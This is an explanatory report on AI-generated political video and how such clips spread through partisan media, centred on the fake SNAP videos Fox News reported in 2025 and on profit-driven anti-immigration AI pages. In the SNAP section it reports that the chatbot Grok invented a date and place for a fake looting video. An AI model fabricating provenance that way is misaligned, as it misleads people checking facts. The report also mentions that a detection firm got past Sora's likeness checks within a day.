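# AI-generated political video and how it spreads through partisan media

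## What AI-generated political video is, and how a clip reaches a partisan audience

AI-generated political video, also called synthetic video, is video that a generative model has made or substantially altered and that somebody uses in a political argument. The people on screen may be real candidates and officials, or they may not exist. Some of the best-known clips since late 2025 show fictional migrants or recipients of food stamps (the US benefit that helps poor households buy groceries), whom a model generated from a typed description. Campaigns, officeholders, hobbyists and people who earn money from views all make these videos.

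In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 articles that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about material that AI had produced or might have produced. Politics came up in 71 of them. The most common political format was video of prominent politicians or establishment figures announcing policies that did not exist, and the other main one was footage of events that never happened. Full Fact chose which claims to check, so these proportions describe its caseload, not everything that circulates online. Its checkers stated that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, wrote "almost certainly" or something close to it in 13 more, and used weaker words or did not assess the question in the remaining 66.

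### From a typed sentence to a talking person

A text-to-video tool starts from a prompt, a description that the user types. *Video generation models as world simulators* (OpenAI, 2024) outlines how the company's first Sora model worked. OpenAI trained one model to write detailed captions for all the videos in its training set. A second network compressed each video into a numerical form, which the engineers cut into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time. They then gave the main model noisy versions of these blocks, together with the caption, and trained it to predict the clean originals. After training on enough videos, the model can produce plausible blocks for almost any caption, because it has learned many regularities, such as how faces turn and how light falls in a shop.

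To generate a clip, the system runs the cleaning process on blocks of pure noise. A language model first expands the user's short prompt into a long description. The video model then removes noise step by step, guided by that description, until the blocks hold a coherent scene, and a decoder converts them into pixels. The user doesn't need to specify much, because the language model expands the prompt and the video model has to fill in every detail. *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*, Weatherbed's article for The Verge, mentions a clip of a Black protester in a gas mask yelling "you will not replace us", a white supremacist slogan. The whole prompt was "Charlottesville rally", the name of the 2017 far-right march in Virginia.

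The first version of Sora produced silent video. To show someone speaking, a tool also has to produce a soundtrack that matches the mouth on screen, and newer models do this by generating picture and sound together. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (Kandinsky Lab, 2026) describes one such model, which generates video and audio in parallel streams, connected in both directions so that each can adjust to the other. It produces a five-second clip with synchronised sound and lip movements.

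Older fakes were made from existing footage. A face-swap used a model to replace one person's face with somebody else's, and a lip-sync edit changed only the speaker's mouth to fit a new recording. Miscaptioned footage needs no technology, as when somebody posts a genuine video of a riot in one country and writes that it happened in another. In all of these cases, a fact-checker who finds the original can compare it with the fake. A clip made from a text prompt has no original, so fact-checkers have to look for visual errors and marks that the tool left in the file, or show that the event could not have taken place. This is probably part of why so many of Full Fact's verdicts were hedged. Text-to-video has not replaced the older methods, and most current tools also accept photographs or video, so a maker can still begin from a real person's picture.

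### Sora 2, and what came after it

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, advertising synchronised dialogue, sound effects and more believable physics in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Google's Veo 3 already generated sound, and ETCentric's *OpenAI Sora 2 Vid Generator Has Sound and Social Features* (2025) described OpenAI as catching up on sound. The bigger change was in how people accessed the tool and shared its videos. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025) reported that OpenAI put the model in a free iPhone app with a vertical feed, where users could scroll through other people's videos, remix them, and make shareable ten-second clips. A ten-second clip with speech is about as long as a phone video of a stranger saying something outrageous, a common format in political social media.

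The app also restricted the use of real people's likenesses. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip to verify their identity, and could then decide who else might use their likeness. Reality Defender, a company that sells detection software, told The Verge that it got around the identity checks less than 24 hours after launch and generated videos of celebrities at will.

Sora was popular only briefly. The app passed 100,000 downloads on its first day, although users needed an invitation, and later passed a million. By January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 on the US iPhone store, according to Appfigures data in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, because it wanted to concentrate its money and staff elsewhere, according to Axios's *OpenAI to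 discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A day later, Axios's *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that the company had also decided against video generation in ChatGPT. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said the API, which let other companies' software use the model, would end on 24 September. In October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back.

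Synthetic video has not become harder to get. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a successor to Veo that is available in the Gemini app and, at no cost, in YouTube Shorts, so people can now generate clips on a platform where they also post them. According to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), the November 2026 version makes clips of up to 15 seconds with lip-synced speech, and free users can try it in two other Google products. Chinese companies compete on quality and price. In the week of 9 to 15 November, two versions of ByteDance's Seedance and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 held sixth to eighth place for video on Arena, a site where people vote between outputs without knowing which model made them, according to 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Another Chinese model, Vidu Q4, costs as little as 0.09 yuan per second in the price list quoted by DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, so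 a ten-second clip can cost under one yuan, or roughly 13 US cents.

Some of the models are also free to download. Kandinsky Lab released its model under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it, and gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) lists at least one downloadable model among the top three in blind human voting. This matters more for politics than the rankings do, because nobody can shut down a model running on somebody's own computer, block its prompts or watermark all its files, as OpenAI could with Sora.

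### Three kinds of clip

The word "deepfake" dates from the face-swapping period, and people now use it loosely for anything synthetic. It is more useful as a narrow term for AI-generated video or audio that shows a real, identifiable person saying or doing something they did not, such as the videos Sora users made of Martin Luther King Jr. Because a deepfake shows a real person, that person, their family or their press office can deny it, and a reporter can check where a politician was when the events supposedly happened.

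Some clips show an invented person as typical of a group. Unlike with a clip of a real person, there is nobody to contact to check whether it is true. In one of the food-stamp videos, a synthetic woman claims to sell her benefits, and Cohen recounts in *Sora AI's Slippery Slope* that Fox News used the clip in its reporting. Such a clip is hard to refute because its claim is about a whole group. Viewers who learn that the woman is synthetic can still think, and some will say, that plenty of real people behave the same way.

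Another category is open ridicule. In October 2025, President Trump posted an AI-generated video in which he wears a crown, flies a fighter jet and dumps brown sludge on protesters. The video makes sense only as mockery. It is also a deepfake by the definition above, since it shows a real man doing something he did not do, so the categories overlap. Ridicule differs from the other categories because viewers can tell it is meant as mockery.

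Viewers can tell that a clip isn't real footage from two kinds of cue. Some are in the picture, like the crown and the sludge in the video of Trump's jet, and stay with the clip wherever it is posted. Others surround it, such as a parody account's name, a caption with a laughing emoji, a hashtag, or the clip's appearance in the Sora feed, where everything was synthetic. Viewers don't need the surrounding cues to recognize the Trump video as fake, but they do for a realistic, slightly exaggerated clip of a furious shopper. Copies usually lose those cues, so a clip posted as a joke on one account can be taken as evidence on the next.

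Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues follow the common academic usage, in which disinformation is false material that its creators and spreaders know to be false, and misinformation is false material that they believe. Both terms depend on what a person believes, so the right label can change each time someone new shares a clip. One person makes a sketch, a second removes the caption because outrage gets more views, and a third shares it in good faith. Anyone caught sharing a fake can also say afterwards that it was obviously satire. Many false clips have no real effect, though. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim.

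### Partisan outlets before AI video

A partisan outlet is a news organisation, channel or influencer whose coverage consistently favours one political side, left or right. Its coverage can still be accurate. *Network Propaganda* (2018), by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, is the best-known study of how such outlets exchange stories with social media. They traced links and shares across some four million American news stories from 2015 onwards, and described a "propaganda pipeline" through which claims moved from fringe sites and forums to better-known influencers and websites, and sometimes on to Fox News. They found that right-wing outlets linked mostly to one another and seldom faced consequences for a false story that pleased their audience. Left-leaning outlets shared an audience with mainstream newsrooms, whose checking stopped more such stories early. The study covered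 mostly written stories around the 2016 election, before realistic AI video existed, so it does not establish how either side treats synthetic clips now.

### The route, step by step

The full route has six steps, and a clip can lose information about its origin at any of them. Few clips go through all six, and some start in the middle, as when a politician posts a video directly to millions of followers.

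The person who makes a clip knows which tool and prompt they used, when they made it, and whether they meant it as a joke. Some of this information goes into the file. Sora put a visible watermark on its videos and embedded Content Credentials, signed data that record which tool made a file. Google's Omni adds a hidden watermark called SynthID. These marks can identify the tool but not the maker's intent, which is usually what people end up arguing about.

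Once a video is posted, viewers learn from its maker only what the maker chooses to write beside it. A post in the Sora app needed no explanation, but a post on TikTok or X does. There the maker may add a caption, turn on the platform's AI label, or do neither. The platform may also remove information from the file. John Collomosse, a research scientist at Adobe, which leads the work on Content Credentials, has acknowledged that social platforms commonly strip this data from uploads.

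A clip tends to lose the most information about its origin when another account reuploads it, often without the original caption, watermark or label. Weatherbed describes a TikTok video, made to look like security-camera footage, of a man catching a baby that has fallen from a window. It had almost two million views, what looked like a blurred-out Sora watermark and no visible AI label, and thousands of commenters asked whether it was real. Screen recording removes the signed data even when nobody intends it, because the recording is a new file. The copy also loses the maker's name, the original date and any comments under the first post that pointed out the fake.

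An influencer who reposts the copy shows it to a large following and adds a claim about what it proves. At this stage viewers lose track of how many sources there are, so five reuploads of one video, or five videos by one maker, look like five separate sources. When an influencer stitches them together, they seem to show a trend.

A partisan outlet may then embed the clip or write an article about it. Writing about it is more damaging, because the article quotes "a woman" and readers can't see the odd hands or the smeared patch where the watermark was. The outlet typically credits the influencer or "a viral video", which is still one or two steps away from the clip's maker. Other outlets can then cite the article instead of the clip.

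Any correction goes on the outlet's own page, so it doesn't reach reuploads of the clip, and earlier readers see it only if they come back. When editors delete an article or rewrite it without a note, outsiders have to rely on archived copies and screenshots to learn what the first version claimed. Since 26 April 2026, nobody has been able to open the Sora app to look for a clip's first post.

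## The food-stamp videos and the Fox News story

The US federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, after Congress failed to agree on funding, and reopened on 12 November. About 42 million people were receiving food stamps through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which pays benefits monthly onto a payment card called an EBT card. According to The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, the Department of Agriculture decided to withhold benefits from 1 November, although it could have drawn on a $5 billion contingency fund. Two judges ruled that the government had to use the fund. The Trump administration offered up to 65 percent of normal benefits and appealed, and the Supreme Court let it keep withholding the money while Congress worked on a deal.

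In late October, SNAP recipients did not know how they would pay for food the following week, and others began to speculate about what they would do. On 22 October a TikTok user claimed that Walmart would lock its doors on 1 November and sell only online and by kerbside pickup. The video had 1.1 million views a week later, according to PolitiFact, and many posts on the subject suggested that people had threatened to rob and loot the stores. Walmart said the claim was false. Fox Business' *Walmart addresses social media rumors that it will close stores* reported that TikTok had removed the videos under its rules on harmful misinformation. Fox Business, the sister channel of Fox News, treated the claim as a rumour within days of Fox News publishing an article about SNAP recipients threatening to ransack shops.

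### Where the clips came from

The best-documented AI clip lasts 15 seconds. A reporter with a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviews a woman on the pavement, who says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth of them for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. "Folks say we're taking advantage," she adds, "but that's how we get by." In *Fact Check*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Duke (2025) traced the clip to the TikTok channel what.if1411, which posted it on 28 October. The channel was open about what it made, with a profile describing it as "the channel of possibilities", a caption ending in the hashtag #AI, and an "AI-generated" notice on the post. Duke also searched the station's website for the interview, failed to identify the reporter there, and showed the clip to a Fox 5 Atlanta veteran, who didn't recognise the reporter either.

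Copies with no AI notice were already on other platforms. Anyone who knew the programme could still have noticed that the sums were wrong, because a family of seven could receive at most $1,571 a month that October, according to Lead Stories (2025). But few people outside SNAP know the maximum benefit, and the copies gave them no other reason to doubt the woman.

Other clips are set in shops. Wilkins's *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, on the technology site Futurism, describes a woman angrily telling an employee that "they" have cut her food stamps, that she won't pay, and that she has babies to feed at home. The American Prospect mentions another clip, in which two women whose EBT cards don't work tell the cashier they will leave without paying. In HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*, Tom Mould, a folklorist who has interviewed SNAP recipients,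 suggests the clips use this setting because the supermarket queue is where most Americans see strangers use EBT cards and form suspicions about who deserves them.

Fake videos of the looting that the Walmart rumour had predicted also appeared. On 2 November an X user posted footage of people rushing out of a store with goods, with the comment "And so the great SNAP war of 2025 begins." Voices in the video shout that Trump has cut them off. When another user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, where the video came from, it answered that the footage was filmed on 12 October 2013 at Walmart stores in Mansfield and Springhill, Louisiana, during a fault in the EBT system. Schenk found in *Fact Check*, another Lead Stories article, that Grok had made this up. After the camera turns a full circle, the left side of the store has a different ceiling. The lettering on the exit sign is garbled, and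 the detection tool Hive put the probability of AI at 99.9 percent. Grok's error is a problem for anyone hoping to use chatbots to check videos, because its answer gave the fake a specific date and place. A similar clip had circulated earlier, and Media Bias Fact Check (2025) listed an AI video of looters at Walmart as false on 30 October.

Some of the clips predated the shutdown. In July 2025 a TikTok account called ai.viral_clips posted a video of a fictional mother of six shouting at an official because she can't use her EBT card for McDonald's Happy Meals. The caption tagged Google's Veo 3 and invited viewers to follow a link and make a similar clip. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women* reported that the video was going viral again in the autumn, alongside a newer Sora clip of a woman complaining that the government had shut off her card. The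 July video was a racist joke and an advertisement for a tool, but by late October, with benefits about to stop, a viewer could take it for news.

Much of the viral material involved no AI. In Vox's *The “welfare queen” stereotype is back* (2025), an interview from 31 October about videos of supposed recipients living in luxury, the journalist Krissy Clark pointed out that one of the videos came from a self-described parody account. In March, Malashenko (2025) had already covered a skit in *Fact Check* about a Michigan woman who has to sell her BMW to keep $4,000 a month in food stamps, and its creator had said that none of it was real. The Root attributes the BMW story to a white TikTok creator whose account appears to be the one behind "FIVE DAYS NO FOOD", an August rant in which a mother says her benefits have fallen from $4,300 a month to $19. Lead Stories found that she had also described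 her rants as satire. Another *Fact Check* by Malashenko (2025) concerned real footage of two women loading two carts of goods into a car, which people shared in November as theft brought on by the SNAP freeze, although it had been online for more than a year.

The human skits lost their context when people reuploaded them, just as the Sora clips did. AI mainly made such videos cheaper to produce, and easier to produce in the week when they would find an audience.

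People on the other side of the argument also made AI videos. A clip posted on 3 November shows Trump supporters queuing at a food bank without their red MAGA hats. Thompson (2025), in *Fact Check*, noted that its creator had labelled it as AI and that it carried a Sora watermark. The Root's *How This A.I. ‘Karen’ on SNAP Has The Internet In Shambles* describes an AI-generated white woman, tearful and dishevelled, who apologises for voting for Trump because she can't feed her children. The account that uploaded it had "notrealai" in its name. Both clips stereotype Trump voters roughly as the others stereotyped Black mothers, though the stereotype of Trump voters has a much shorter history.

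### The article, from Friday to Sunday

Fox News Digital published its article in mid-afternoon on Friday 31 October, under the headline "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints* recovered the original text from an archived copy on the Wayback Machine. The writer, a freelance production assistant, began by reporting that recipients were expressing outrage on social media and that some were threatening to ransack stores if their payments didn't arrive on 1 November.

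The Fox article used social media posts as evidence. In one, a mother says it is the taxpayer's responsibility to take care of her children. In another, a woman asks how she is supposed to feed seven children with "seven different baby daddies". The news site Blavity lists a third, of a woman threatening to shoplift groceries, and the trade publication Grocery Dive mentions a Walmart employee who said he had gone home because people were "bum-rushing" the store and stealing. Cohen probably mixed up the clips in saying that Fox used the one of a woman selling her stamps. The outlets that went through the article don't mention that clip, and the New York Times wrote that Fox had fallen for "a similar fake video".

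The article also quoted Brett Cooper, a paid Fox News contributor, who had discussed the woman with seven children on her own YouTube channel and called the video "insane". Her reaction made the clip look more newsworthy but added no evidence that it was real, since she had seen the same few seconds of video as everybody else. The influencer step of the route was unusually short in this case because Cooper was already working with Fox.

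Fox could have found warnings with a search. Duke captured the Atlanta clip's AI notice on 30 October, and according to Blavity, people had been calling videos like those in the article fake and racist for days before Fox published it.

Critics caught the error within about a day. Tim Miller, a host at the anti-Trump outlet The Bulwark and an MSNBC analyst, mocked Fox on X for its "interesting news judgment" in building an article on a woman with seven baby daddies. In the post as Blavity quotes it, he objects to the choice of story and doesn't mention AI. On Saturday 1 November the Tennessee Holler, a progressive outlet, wrote that Fox had fallen for a racist AI video and changed the story when called out. The same day, the CNN reporter Andrew Kaczynski posted screenshots of the old and new headlines side by side. Raw Story's *Fox News mocked after network ‘fell for racist AI video’* quotes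 both posts. The first version was therefore online for a day and a half at most.

Fox gave the article a new headline, "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral". It replaced the subheading about a mother who expected taxpayers to feed her children with one about benefits ending on 1 November, rewrote the opening sentence to describe an apparently AI-generated video, and removed Cooper's commentary. It kept several of the quotations but added that the video appeared to be AI-generated. Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* points out that the address and timestamp stayed the same, and that the shortened text still referred to "the same woman" as though she were a real person. Fox also added an editor's note at the bottom, acknowledging that the article had "previously reported on some videos that appear to have been generated by AI" but had done so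 "without noting that", and saying that this had been corrected.

On Sunday, TheWrap asked Fox for comment and got no immediate reply. DePaolo's *'Gobsmacking'*, in Mediaite, reported that Brian Stelter of CNN called the episode "gobsmacking" in his newsletter that day and included the editor's note in his description. Fox later took the article down altogether. The only response from Fox in this coverage appears in the Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times article mentioned above, where a spokesperson confirmed the removal and did not elaborate.

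### Did the editor's note describe the mistake?

Techdirt argues that Fox should have retracted the story. In its view, leaving out a detail about the videos was a small part of the problem, because the whole article depended on the assumption that real SNAP recipients were making real threats. Once the women turned out to be AI-generated, there was nothing left to report. A reader who arrived on Sunday through an old link would have thought that Fox had set out to cover a wave of AI videos.

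Fox has never publicly defended its handling of the story, but there are points in the note's favor. It admits an error, and it appeared on the page where old links led. Its phrase "some videos" was also more accurate than Techdirt's claim that the story rested entirely on AI. HuffPost reported that the woman who called her children the taxpayer's responsibility was a real person. Someone had edited her video so that viewers could no longer tell she was joking.

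Fox's revised article kept her quotation and added that her video appeared to be AI-generated, according to both Wilkins and Raw Story. If HuffPost is right, Fox first presented a real woman's joke as a sincere demand and then, in its correction, wrongly told readers that her video appeared to be AI-generated. Blavity also called her clip AI. Futurism corrected its article about the affair because it had got several references to specific videos wrong. Estimates of how much of Fox's material was synthetic range from "at least some" in Business Insider's *AI fakes are duping Fox News, Newsmax* to "many" on the website of the radio station WJBC and "some or all" in Grocery Dive. Nobody in this coverage establishes whether the Walmart employee was real.

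Techdirt's main point still holds. The note left out the original headline, the claim about ransacking and the fact that Fox had removed its own contributor's remarks, which are the details a reader of Friday's version would have remembered. Fox then took down the page, including the note, so anyone who looked for the story later would have found neither the claim nor the admission.

Miller and the media critic Parker Molloy argued that the article would have been bad journalism even if every woman in it had been real, because a few angry people on TikTok don't show what 42 million recipients are planning. Checking for AI would have spared Fox the embarrassment, but it wouldn't have justified the headline. Grocers would have noticed a wave of theft, but Doug Baker of their trade body FMI told Grocery Dive that its members' security council had seen no change and no reason to bring in extra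 measures.

### Whether the clips went out on television

Accounts differ on whether Fox covered the videos on television. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a database of AI incidents, filed the episode as *Fox News Spreads Misinformation After Airing Racist AI-Generated SNAP Videos* (2025). The machine-written description under that title says Fox reported on the videos but doesn't mention a broadcast. TheWrap wrote that Fox had removed references to "on-air" commentary by its contributor, but the commentary it identifies is Cooper's, on YouTube. The OECD title and the phrase "on-air" could easily have led later writers to assume there was a television segment.

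The archived copies show a web article. None of the detailed accounts of it names a Fox programme, presenter or broadcast time for the clips, so the claim that Fox News aired them is unsupported. However, Business Insider reported that Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel, aired a segment similar to Fox's story. The American Prospect separately quotes the Newsmax presenter Rob Schmitt telling viewers that people sell their benefits or spend them on nails and hair, although SNAP doesn't cover cosmetic services. His guest, the Republican senator Ron Johnson, did not dispute the claim, and the Prospect doesn't connect the claim with any clip.

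### The "welfare queen", and who gets SNAP

Most of these videos show a "welfare queen," the stereotype of a mother, almost always a Black single mother, who lives comfortably on benefits she doesn't need or hasn't earned. The phrase goes back to Linda Taylor of Chicago, who collected welfare money under several false identities in the 1970s, wore furs and drove an expensive car. The Chicago Tribune gave her the label, according to The American Prospect, and Ronald Reagan used her story in his 1976 presidential campaign. Taylor did commit fraud, but her biographer Josh Levin, quoted by HuffPost, argues that her "larger-than-life example" left a lasting and inaccurate impression of everybody else on public aid. The Prospect calls her a Black woman, while HuffPost says her race was ambiguous.

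The image outlived Reagan's campaigns and crossed party lines. In 1996, under Bill Clinton, Congress passed a law that made public assistance much harder to get. The New Republic, then a centre-left magazine, urged him to sign it on a cover with a photograph of a Black woman smoking as she looked after her child. The political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock, who has studied how the stereotype shaped that debate, told the Prospect that stereotypes, once learned, stay "chronically accessible", so a politician or a video can revive them after years of disuse. She also thinks this one has spread to working-class white people, which fits the popularity of the Michigan skits.

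In 1976, a politician who wanted to stereotype welfare recipients needed a real person like Linda Taylor. Techdirt argues that partisan writers likewise used to search social media for someone outrageous enough to stand for a whole group, but that users can now generate one with AI. The sociologist Anna Branch is more sceptical about how much the videos matter. "People didn't need videos," she told the Prospect, because those inclined to believe the story already did. Skits by human actors lend her view some support, since Vox reports that they also drew millions of views. If the skits can do as well as Sora videos, the appetite for the story explains more of the videos' popularity than the technology does.

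The programme's records differ greatly from what the clips show. Two-thirds of participants are children, people over 60 or people with disabilities, Clark told Vox. US-born citizens make up 89.4 percent, PolitiFact reports, citing Department of Agriculture figures. The average household receives $332 a month and the average household with children $574, according to the Prospect, compared with the $2,500 in the Atlanta clip. More than half of the households with children have earnings from work, according to *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, a bulletin from the US health policy research organisation KFF.

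Some outlets that corrected the clips overstated the white share of SNAP recipients. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025) states that most recipients are non-Hispanic white people, and HuffPost writes of a white majority. In the Pew Research Center figures that HuffPost cites, white people make up 44.6 percent of adult recipients and 31.5 percent of child recipients. They are the largest group, as KFF says, but not a majority. *‘Digital blackface’*, from the Atlanta station WSB-TV, also attributes a white share of 62 percent to Pew, and the two sets of figures can't both be right unless they count Hispanic people differently. Most of these outlets agree on a Black share of about 27 percent, around twice the Black share of the US population. Black Americans therefore do rely on SNAP more than average, but the Prospect finds no concrete evidence that they are more likely to get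 benefits improperly or to sell them.

KFF reports that more than 98 percent of food-stamp recipients were eligible, and HuffPost cites a 2018 Congressional Research Service report that found recipient fraud in about 14 of every 10,000 participating households. Neither figure directly measures what the Atlanta clip claims, because an eligible person can still sell benefits, and the second figure covers only cases that officials investigated and proved. The true fraud rate must be higher by some unknown amount, but it would have to be many dozens of times higher for the woman interviewed in the clip to be typical.

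### How many people saw the clips, and what they made of them

KFF, which monitors social media for health misinformation, identified several of the AI videos that collected millions of views within days. These view counts are the best measure of the videos' reach, but a rough one, because they count plays rather than people and KFF picked out examples without trying to add up the whole set. They also don't show whether viewers were fooled, amused or disgusted.

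The New York Times examined a TikTok video of a reporter interviewing a woman about selling food stamps, either the Atlanta clip or a very similar one, and used AI tools to help classify more than 3,000 comments. Nearly two-thirds of the commenters responded as though the video were real. Hundreds called the woman a criminal, some in openly racist terms, and others attacked food stamps themselves. But commenters are a small and unusually provoked minority of viewers, and someone who spots a fake may scroll past without commenting, so the share of all viewers who believed the clip could be well below two-thirds. The Times also couldn't tell whether any of the comments came from inauthentic accounts.

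Believing a clip is different from being influenced by it. Axios found a user who had identified a video as fake and still urged others to share it, because it matched what they thought about SNAP fraud. A correction changes little for people like that. Axios also suggests that the videos "seemingly influenced" commenters to turn against the programme, but the comments can't establish this. Someone who writes under a fake video that this is why the government is taking SNAP away may have held that view long before seeing it.

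Neither KFF nor the Times ran an experiment to find out whether the food-stamp videos changed anyone's views of SNAP. That would require showing the clips to one randomly chosen group and something else to another, then asking both about the program. KFF says only that the videos were "potentially contributing" to misconceptions. The Prospect makes a stronger claim, that the stereotype "proved effective" as a justification for the pause in benefits, but bases it on what politicians and presenters said, not on a survey.

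Even less is known about the Fox article's audience. Readership figures for the day or so before the rewrite and the weeks after it would show how much of the original audience the correction reached, but Fox gave none in its replies to reporters. Kaczynski's screenshots spread widely among people who follow media news, many of whom had probably never seen the first version.

### What the makers and the tool companies did

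OpenAI told Axios that it watermarks Sora's videos and acts when it detects misuse or receives a report. Google referred Axios to a policy that prohibits hate speech and misinformation. HuffPost asked OpenAI whether the SNAP clips broke its rules, but OpenAI did not reply. OpenAI's rules ban slurs and graphic violence, and the Atlanta clip contains neither. It shows a woman calmly describing a crime that never happened, so a filter for banned words or images would find little to flag.

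OpenAI had moved faster when the person depicted was real. It paused all depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, according to AfroTech. The woman in Atlanta is invented, so she has no estate to make such a request, and state laws on candidate deepfakes don't apply because they protect real people running for office. The real SNAP recipients whom viewers blamed for her words could complain only to the platforms and whoever had posted the video.

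Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos on social media, messaged a TikTok account that was posting clips of Black women complaining about declined EBT cards. He told its owner that the money would never be worth the damage. The owner didn't answer, and then deleted the video.

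## Anti-immigration videos and other political clips made for money

Few of the people who made the food-stamp clips have explained why. Makers of similar videos about Britain have said much more, because reporters tracked some of them down and others sell lessons in making such videos.

On 15 May 2026 the BBC published "Anti-immigration AI videos traced to overseas fakers", an investigation by its Panorama programme and its podcast Top Comment. According to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026), the reporters found that somebody in Sri Lanka was running Great British People, a Facebook page supposedly based in Yorkshire. They used Meta's transparency tools to trace another page, Britain Today, to Sri Lanka. Accounts in the United States, Vietnam and the Maldives promoted similar material. Daily Mirror (2026), another Sri Lankan newspaper, reported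 that the network consisted of dozens of linked Facebook and Instagram accounts.

The clips showed a Britain ruined by immigration and Islam, with Sharia law in Parliament and decaying cities. One recent video on Great British People, of an elderly man crying over his pension, had more than 1.3 million views. Some creators acknowledged making the clips mainly for engagement and advertising revenue. Daily FT does not report how much they earned or mention any removals by Meta.

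### A page in Pakistan and an academy in Sri Lanka

*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026), from the British non-profit newsroom The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes a man in Pakistan who says he earned around $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page ("slop" is slang for cheap, mass-produced AI content). The page had 192,000 followers and was also called Britain Today, but it was probably not the one the BBC placed in Sri Lanka. One of his videos was a deepfake of Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, standing in Islamic dress at a Downing Street lectern and calling Britain a "proud Muslim country". It had about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. He also runs accounts that share Quran verses.

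He sent the reporters a tutorial of the kind he had learned from. The presenter asks Google's chatbot Gemini for trending news, pastes a summary of the US-Iran war into CapCut, a video editor that generates a clip from the text, and then uses ChatGPT to make the thumbnail. These steps require no knowledge of British politics and little English. The man also copied real protest footage from X and TikTok. He told the reporters that his English was poor and that he hadn't looked at what the videos said, although they thought it unlikely that he had missed the many visual clues to their content. He deleted many of the posts after they contacted him, but the Starmer video stayed on Instagram until the Bureau flagged the accounts and Meta took them down, citing its rules on hate speech, harassment, misinformation and inauthentic behaviour.

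The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, describes a larger operation in *Hate for profit* (2025). Its analysts started with a small cluster of pages and found others through shared administrators, identical advertising copy and recurring mistakes such as "fallow" for "follow". They found 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups linked to Sri Lanka, with a combined 1.6 million followers and members, though that total presumably counts some people more than once. More than 90 percent of the pages and groups carried content about migration, most of it hostile.

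The operator also ran a paid "online academy" that taught people to earn money from Facebook. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) names him as Geeth Sooriyapura and quotes his reason for targeting old people: "they are the ones who don't like immigrants." He claims to have earned $300,000 through Facebook pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. That figure is hard to trust because he sells courses on making money and so has an incentive to exaggerate.

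He taught his trainees that AI-generated reels (short videos) go viral up to ten times faster than other content. But according to ISD, the network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, used material from a real anti-migrant rally in London. Its most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, drew 123,000 likes. Generative tools gave the operators a steady supply of material between real events. Two politicians from Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration, shared posts from the network.

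The same formula has been used in videos about Australia. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* describes a page run by people in Sri Lanka, where some of these videos had more than a million views. In Britain, such videos have continued to appear despite the exposés. Full Fact's *Videos of people giving their views on immigration are AI fakes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Facebook users were sharing fake street interviews about immigration that contained Google's hidden watermark. In November Lead Stories debunked a clip of a crowd in Gosport chanting "Deport". There had been real anti-immigration protests in the town, but the clip's caption identified it as AI.

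### What the British fact-checks can show

Reporters find these pages by following leads, so their cases can't show how many British fakes come from people who want money. The October 2026 study by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues covers a wider range of material. They searched Full Fact's website for "AI", "artificial" and related words, and monitored new articles until the end of March 2026. They also added others that the charity's internal records had marked as possibly AI-related, and removed false matches by hand. Of the 112 items, 66 were videos. In 21 of those, the suspected AI was only in the soundtrack, often an imitation of Starmer's voice over slides or muted real footage. The other 45 had possibly synthetic pictures.

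The researchers classified each item by topic, evidence of AI involvement and potential for harm. The most common evidence was a glitch in the picture or sound, found in 68 cases, while 36 had watermarks. To judge harm, they asked whether the item created a substantially false impression, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people could and might act on it in a way that mattered. They found that 46 items met all the conditions. These are judgements about potential harm, and the researchers say that proving actual harm would take further work. The assessment was also not fully independent, since three of the four researchers work for Full Fact and the fourth developed the harm model.

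The researchers found items on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok and X, with more on Facebook and the more viral ones on X. Full Fact reviews posts that Facebook and Instagram users flag, which raises the Facebook count, and the researchers don't draw firm conclusions about platforms. Full Fact also chooses which claims to check and tends to drop inconclusive investigations, so the sample leans towards clear-cut cases. Confirmed or suspected AI accounted for 24 percent of Full Fact's fact-checks in the study period, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

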